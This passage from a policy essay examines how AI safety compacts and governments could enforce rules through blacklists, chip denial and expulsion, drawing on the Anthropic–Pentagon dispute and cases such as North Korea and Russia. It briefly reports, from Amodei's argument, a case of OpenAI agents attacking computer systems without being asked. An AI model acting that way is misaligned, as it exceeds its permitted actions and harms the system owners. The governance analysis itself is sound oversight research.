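The American government has also used a blacklist against one of its own leading developers. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that forbade their use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion:

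- In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept.
- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

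The designation bars Claude from Defense Department work, including work by contractors. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

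The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The worry has some basis, because a supplier that can change its product remotely has a power that a rifle maker lacks. But the same reasoning would apply to every company that updates its software and has views on how customers should use it.

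Critics focused on the ruling's reach. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

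On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

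Anthropic has easily survived the designation. It could still sell to everyone outside defence work, and by November it had filed to go public. A blacklist that binds one customer, even a very large one, does limited damage to a company with many others.

The case matters more for the incentives of companies that accept safety rules. Suppose an AI compact forbade its members to supply models for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then demanded "any lawful use". A member could lose its defence business by keeping the rule, or win the contract by breaking it. The government's demand would therefore increase G, the gain from a breach, in the formula. Other members could expel a company that accepted the demand, but the government could penalise one that refused. Only legislation would fully remove the conflict, because a contract for any lawful use would not include a use that Congress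 had outlawed.

### Three proposals for withholding chips and markets

Researchers have proposed tying this kind of exclusion to safety rules. Three of the most detailed proposals would act mainly against countries and leave each country to control its own companies.

| Proposal | What triggers the penalty | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | A country's regulation of AI falls short of international standards | An international organisation certifies countries, and each member enforces the result in its own law | Members bar imports that contain the country's AI, and may stop selling it chips |
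| Secure Chips Agreement | A country stays outside an international AI agency or fails to meet its safeguards | The agency monitors compliance, and the chip-exporting countries act on it | No large quantities of advanced chips until the country complies |
| MIRI draft agreement | Very large training runs, banned research or hidden chips | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Loss of chips, then sanctions, then sabotage or seizure of hardware |

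*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes **jurisdictional certification**, modelled on FATF and international aviation. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries enforce international safety standards, and it can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country does not. Under the proposal, an International AI Organization would judge whether a country properly licenses its frontier developers and large data centres. Members would then refuse goods and services made with AI from a country that failed.

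Trager and colleagues' most useful idea is to make banning trade with offenders a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an offender would put its own certificate at risk. Normally each country would rather leave it to others to give up that trade. Under this rule, governments would enforce the ban by default and would have to organise to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could break down if a country with a large market left, because other members might then stop enforcing the ban too.

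An import ban on AI would also be harder to enforce than one on diamonds. A customs officer can open a parcel of diamonds, but cannot easily tell which model helped to design a car or write a program. Banning chip exports, which Trager and colleagues leave as an option, looks like the stronger of the two measures.

The **Secure Chips Agreement** would penalize noncompliant countries only by denying them chips. Belfield models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may not export nuclear material to a country without international safeguards. Few governments would have to take part, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together control the supply of advanced chips. A country that lost access would regain it by complying.

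This would correct the main fault of today's controls, which offer Chinese developers no way to regain access. Belfield argues that even China would gain a path to looser restrictions, although he expected the agency to start with American allies only. He accepts that the plan would encourage smuggling and rival chipmakers, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows some countries advanced chips and refuses others. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was fairly small and that a Chinese alternative was years or decades away. The later smuggling estimates and Huawei's growth make both judgements look optimistic.

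The agreement would also depend on exporting governments putting safety ahead of sales and diplomacy. American policy on selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China changed several times in two years, for reasons unrelated to how safely Chinese companies trained their models. A country that met every safeguard could reasonably doubt that it would get its chips.

**The MIRI draft** goes furthest, because Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Smaller runs above 10²² operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep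 their chips in a monitored facility.

The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, including over surprise inspections, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres, much as Russia can block action in the Kimberley Process. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and by requiring the agreement's technical staff to tell both everything they learn. If one country vetoed action on its own breach, the other could still find out and leave the agreement. The threat of withdrawal is probably the main deterrent available, since either country could restart the race.

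### Countries that stay out

All three plans have to deal with a country that refuses to join. The problem is worst for the MIRI draft, because one outsider that built a dangerous superintelligence would defeat the draft's purpose. The MIRI Technical Governance Team responds that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls the chips.

The coalition would first offer inducements. Members could use its supervised computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of monitoring. Members would deny outsiders advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and ban imports of outsiders' AI services. They would also forbid their own citizens to help with banned research abroad, since a few experienced researchers could greatly help a small programme. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. If an outsider still moved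 towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to countries that seek dangerous technology, but both show how difficult the last steps are. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and stopping Iran has involved repeated sabotage. The team accepts that a pause that doesn't cover every country cannot remove the danger entirely. Attacking another country's data centres could also start a war, and a government that expected such an attack might rush to finish its AI system first.

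Chip denial would be more effective than sanctions were against North Korea if China belonged to the coalition, because an excluded country would have no supplier of advanced chips and little prospect of building its own industry. If China stayed out, then once Huawei had chips to spare, it could sell them to any country the coalition cut off. The current American chip controls work against a later agreement because they encourage China to build the one industry that could supply excluded countries.

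## When expulsion ends oversight

A group that expels a member usually loses the right to inspect it. Testing of Russian athletes fell by two-thirds after WADA suspended Russia's anti-doping agency, and diamond smuggling grew after the Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic. India built reactors that no inspector could enter while suppliers refused to trade with it. If the members of an AI compact expelled a developer, they could likewise know less about a company they already had reason to distrust. They would have to decide whether deterring other members from breaking the agreement was worth that loss.

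### The group's decision

The formula in the first section describes a member deciding whether to comply. Once the group has caught a member in a breach, it has a decision of its own, and a simple version is:

expel if n × d × H > h_out − h_in

The left side is the value of deterrence, where n is the number of remaining members, d is the fall in each one's chance of a breach, and H is the harm from a breach. The right side is the harm that expulsion adds, where h_in is the harm the group expects from the accused if it stays and h_out is the harm it expects if the accused is outside.

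In an illustrative case, five members remain, the expulsion lowers each one's chance of a breach by 4 percentage points, and a breach does 100 units of harm. Deterrence then prevents 5 × 0.04 × 100 = 20 units of expected harm. The group should expel the accused if doing so would raise the expected harm from the accused from 10 to 25, an increase of 15, but not if it would raise it to 40, an increase of 30.

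A larger group has more members to deter. With fifty remaining members, the same expulsion would be worth 200, and the group should expel the member in both cases. An expulsion can therefore be worthwhile for a trade association with two hundred members even if it would not be for a group of six AI developers.

The group should compare expulsion with lighter penalties as well as with doing nothing. In the first case above, expulsion brings a net gain of 5. If a lighter penalty lowered the others' chance of a breach by only 2 points but kept the accused under inspection, leaving the accused's expected harm at 10, the net gain would be 10.

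Expulsion can even make the other members less careful, in which case d is negative. If the expelled company prospers, the other members learn that the penalty is bearable. If it advances faster without the rules, they have more to gain by relaxing their own precautions to keep up. Nobody can measure d in advance, and h_out is a forecast about a company the group will no longer inspect.

### Three departures

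In three cases, a member's departure ended some or all of the oversight it had accepted. Only the Council of Europe expelled anyone, so the other two cases are evidence about the harm of losing a member, not about whether expulsion deters violations.

| Member | How it left | Oversight that ended | Oversight that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Ordered inspectors out in December 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 | All inspection on the ground | Satellite images |
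| Russia | The Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 | The human rights court's power over acts after 16 September 2022 | Cases about earlier acts |
| Twitter | Left the EU's disinformation code in May 2023 | Regular reports under the code | The Digital Services Act |

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the inspectors soon found signs of undeclared plutonium, and North Korea refused to let them into two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. On 10 June 1994 the agency's board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid. Three days later North Korea left the agency.

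The agency argued that leaving made no difference to inspections, because North Korea had accepted them in a separate agreement. North Korea disagreed. A deal with the United States that October bypassed the dispute. The United States promised to arrange for new power reactors, and North Korea froze its existing nuclear plants at Yongbyon and let inspectors monitor the freeze, which they did for eight years.

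The deal collapsed in late 2002. American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying fuel oil under the deal stopped deliveries. North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In its statement on leaving the treaty, it complained that two of the agency's resolutions had called it "a criminal" (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*).

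In February 2003, the IAEA saw signs of activity at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in satellite images. According to the IAEA's chronology, the agency said that "without inspectors on the ground" it could not verify whether North Korea had restarted the reactor. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in July 2007, after new talks, and left again in April 2009.

North Korea's case shows how much a group can lose when inspectors go, but it is not an argument against expulsion, because North Korea chose to leave. The inspectors had not made the country safe, since they monitored only the frozen plants and could not see the alleged enrichment programme.

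The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, has a court, the European Court of Human Rights, where people can bring cases against governments under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council suspended Russia's right to take part in its main bodies on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia announced on 15 March that it was leaving, and the Council expelled it the next day. Only members can belong to the convention, so Russia had to leave that too. The European Court of Human Rights (2022) ruled that the convention bound Russia until 16 September, six months after the expulsion. The court can still decide cases about acts up to that date, but not about anything Russia has done since.

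Sources disagree about how much Russians lost. *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) points out that Russians had filed more cases than anyone else, and that leaving helped President Putin's government by ending those filings. The European Stability Initiative's *Why Russia had to be expelled from the Council of Europe* argues that access to the court is worth little if a government can ignore its most important rulings. When Russia left the convention, it still had 2,129 judgments and decisions to carry out in full, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022). But Agence Europe's *Russia is no longer State Party to European Convention on Human Rights* reported that in June 2022 Russia's parliament had passed a law letting the state stop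 enforcing judgments made after 15 March, which suggests that the court's rulings had some effect.

Steininger (2021) found that human rights bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa have been reluctant to suspend or expel members because they worry about the effect on the population and on civil society. The Council of Europe had an unusually strong reason to act against Russia, which had invaded another member. It also had 46 remaining members, so even a small deterrent effect on each could add up.

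Twitter's departure did less damage. It left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Signatories had to report regularly on the advertising revenue they had denied to people who spread disinformation, the political advertisements they had accepted or rejected, and the manipulation they had detected, according to Cyprus Mail's *Twitter cannot hide from EU rules after exit from code* (2023). Twitter's reporting was already poor. Earlier that year, it had been the only major platform to submit an incomplete report (The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023)).

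Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who announced Twitter's exit from the code, wrote, "You can run but you can't hide." Euronews' *Bye bye birdie* (2023) explained that from 25 August 2023 the Digital Services Act would bind every platform with more than 45 million monthly users, whether or not it took part in the code. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the Act for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted data. The law therefore kept X under outside scrutiny, but the fine came two and a half years after the company left and covered only some of what the code had asked for.

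### What happens to suspended countries

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, the two political scientists who commented on Russia's exit, have collected every known case of a country leaving a formal international organisation. In an article for Good Authority's *Good to know*, they count 488 exits from 1914 to 2022, across 534 organisations. Countries chose to withdraw in 387 cases, and the other 101 were suspensions, including the few true expulsions. Almost 70 percent of suspensions followed a coup, a seriously flawed election or a similar retreat from democracy. Almost 80 percent of suspended countries later returned, compared with half of those that withdrew.

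Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated how much suspension harms a country using a commercial index that scores political risk from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer countries. A coup frightens investors whether or not anyone suspends the country, so they had to separate the effect of suspension from the effect of the coup. They compared each country with itself from 1984 to 2017 and controlled for coups, repression, wars and the previous year's score. In a second version, they first modelled which countries were likely to break the rules.

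Suspension was associated with a fall of 2.7 points, or 18 percent of a standard deviation. A narrower score for investment risk also fell, but that fall was not statistically significant in the second version. The losses were in poorer countries, and richer ones showed no measurable loss. Suspended countries were also more likely to face sanctions from other bodies afterwards. In April 2012, for example, West African states and the African Union suspended Guinea-Bissau, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in May.

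Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that suspension alone had no effect on a country's level of democracy, the time until its next election or its chance of civil war. The high rate of return is therefore weak evidence that suspension works, especially as organisations sometimes readmit countries that have not met all the conditions. However, suspensions occur in only about 1 percent of the country-years in the data, so a modest effect on reform would be easy to miss. The tests also cover only the suspended country, so they cannot show whether its neighbours became less likely to have a coup, which is the deterrence that d measures.

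Some governments leave before anyone can punish them. Greece's military rulers quit the Council of Europe in 1969, just before a vote on suspending the country, and Greece rejoined in 1974 after the regime fell. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 under a similar threat. Other governments leave after they are punished. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had coups between 2020 and 2023, and African regional organisations suspended all three, according to Good Authority. The three countries formed an alliance and left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025. The bloc lost most of its influence over how and when they would hold elections.

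### What an AI compact would stop seeing

An expelled AI developer could send away its embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants such evaluators to check a company's safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. A developer might keep its evaluators after expulsion to reassure customers, but the other members could no longer require it to.

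Incident reports also help the companies that receive them. Amodei based part of his argument on a case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the same thing had happened to it. Other companies can learn from an accident only if they hear about it, so a compact that expelled a developer would lose a source of warnings about its remaining members' models.

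The group could still test an expelled company's products by buying access to them. It could not test models that the company used only internally, and those may matter most. Amodei's main worry is that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, and a company can use a model for that work long before selling it. An expelled developer could run a dangerous model for months without outsiders knowing it existed.

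An expelled developer could also publish its model weights, which would let anyone run the model and remove its safeguards. Nobody could recall the copies, even if the group later readmitted the company. A company that makes its money by selling access has good reason not to give away its best model. The risk is greater with a developer that has fallen behind and wants to take customers from the leaders.

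An expelled developer could also move abroad, though its researchers could relocate faster than its data centres. There it might eventually buy chips from China's separate industry. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that companies outside an international agreement would have no safety costs and so would undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments to stay out. An expelled developer could put similar pressure on a compact by hiring its members' staff and offering their customers lower prices.

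An expelled member could also found a rival group with looser rules, as the three Sahel states did. The group would give its members a safety label to show customers, many of whom would not know how it differed from the original compact's. Every member of the original compact would then have a better outside option, so V in the first formula would fall for all of them.

### Expelling the leading developer

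These losses would be small if the expelled company were far behind the frontier and large if it were in the lead. In the illustrative units above, expulsion might raise the expected harm a weak developer causes from 10 to 15, and the expected harm the leader causes from 10 to 60. If deterrence is worth 20, the group gains a net 15 by expelling the weak developer and loses a net 30 by expelling the leader.

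The leading developer can work this out too, so it has little reason to expect expulsion even if the others prove that it broke the rules. In the first formula, p is therefore close to zero. This makes the threat least effective against the company whose breach could do the most harm.

The other members would have further reasons to hesitate, since they would lose the leader's dues and its information about threats, and could no longer say that their compact covered the frontier. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas observe in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that an exit harms the members that remain as well as the one that leaves. They also report that a founding member's withdrawal can speed an organisation's collapse and lead others to leave.

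Governments seem to make the same calculation. Countries with strong economies, oil or an alliance with a regional power are less likely to be suspended, according to Good Authority. Russia kept its place in many institutions after 2014 and 2022. According to *The Limits of Expulsion*, the reasons include whether the dominant power wants an expulsion and whether the procedures make one feasible. The Council of Europe did expel Russia, despite its oil, its nuclear weapons and its contribution to the Council's budget, which was one of the largest, but only after Russia launched a full-scale invasion of another member. A leading AI developer's breach would probably be much less blatant.

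The group could try to bind itself in advance, for example by letting outside arbitrators decide whether a member had broken the agreement and making expulsion automatic if it had. This would make the threat more believable, but members who expected to suffer from the expulsion could still change the rule before it took effect. A legal backstop is more reliable, because if a regulator would keep inspecting the developer after its expulsion, the group would lose less by expelling it and have less reason to back down.

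The leader may also threaten to leave if the group penalises it at all. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that countries carry out fewer than 10 percent of their threats to withdraw, according to a review by the political scientist Robert Keohane. Members of a compact could therefore reasonably impose a moderate penalty despite such a threat. But companies might follow through more often than countries, because leaving a voluntary compact takes only a letter.

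### Penalties that keep inspectors inside

A group can withdraw the benefits of membership and keep the duties, as FATF did when it suspended Russia. An AI compact could take several things from a developer that broke the rules:

- its vote on new standards and on other members' cases
- its place at technical meetings and its early sight of draft standards
- its right to advertise its models as meeting the group's standards

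The developer would still have to admit evaluators and report incidents, and it could have to pay for extra inspections. The compact should specify these penalties in advance. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several international organisations barred it from taking part in their work. *Outcasting the Aggressor* (Buscemi, 2022) considers whether this was legal where the organisations' rules did not explicitly provide for it.

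Critics of mild penalties can point to the Council of Europe's earlier treatment of Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly suspended the Russian delegates' voting rights, which the European Stability Initiative calls "a very mild response". The delegates stayed away, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues. The assembly restored their rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea. Losing a vote might have just as little effect on a leading AI developer.

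Expelling Russia from the Council of Europe in 2014 would probably not have made it give up Crimea either, and it would have ended the European Court of Human Rights' power over new acts years earlier. Because Russia was still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, the court was able to rule in July 2025 on abuses from the first months of the full-scale invasion. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly was wrong to restore Russia's voting rights before Russia had met the demands behind the penalty. The Financial Action Task Force was firmer with South Africa, keeping it on the grey list until it had dealt with the last two items in its action plan.

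A group can also fine a member heavily and keep inspecting it. Each member could deposit a large sum with a neutral body when it joined and forfeit some of it for a breach. The neutral body would already hold the money, so the group could collect without the offender's cooperation. American companies would need legal advice first, because the Supreme Court counted the dressmakers' fines against them in the 1941 boycott case.

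North Korea's departure from the IAEA three days after losing its aid suggests that even a mild penalty fails if the accused responds by shutting inspectors out. A compact can prepare for this by having each developer sign a contract with its evaluators that stays in force for a fixed period after the developer leaves. The European convention has a six-month notice period, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft treaty would require a departing country to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its AI computing clusters. A court could enforce the developer's contract, which would give the compact limited legal backing.

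Expulsion makes more sense once a developer has broken that contract or refused to let evaluators in. The group then has little oversight left to lose, so h_out is much closer to h_in. Even a modest deterrent effect on the other members can then justify the penalty. The American chemical distributors, for example, expelled companies for refusing an audit.
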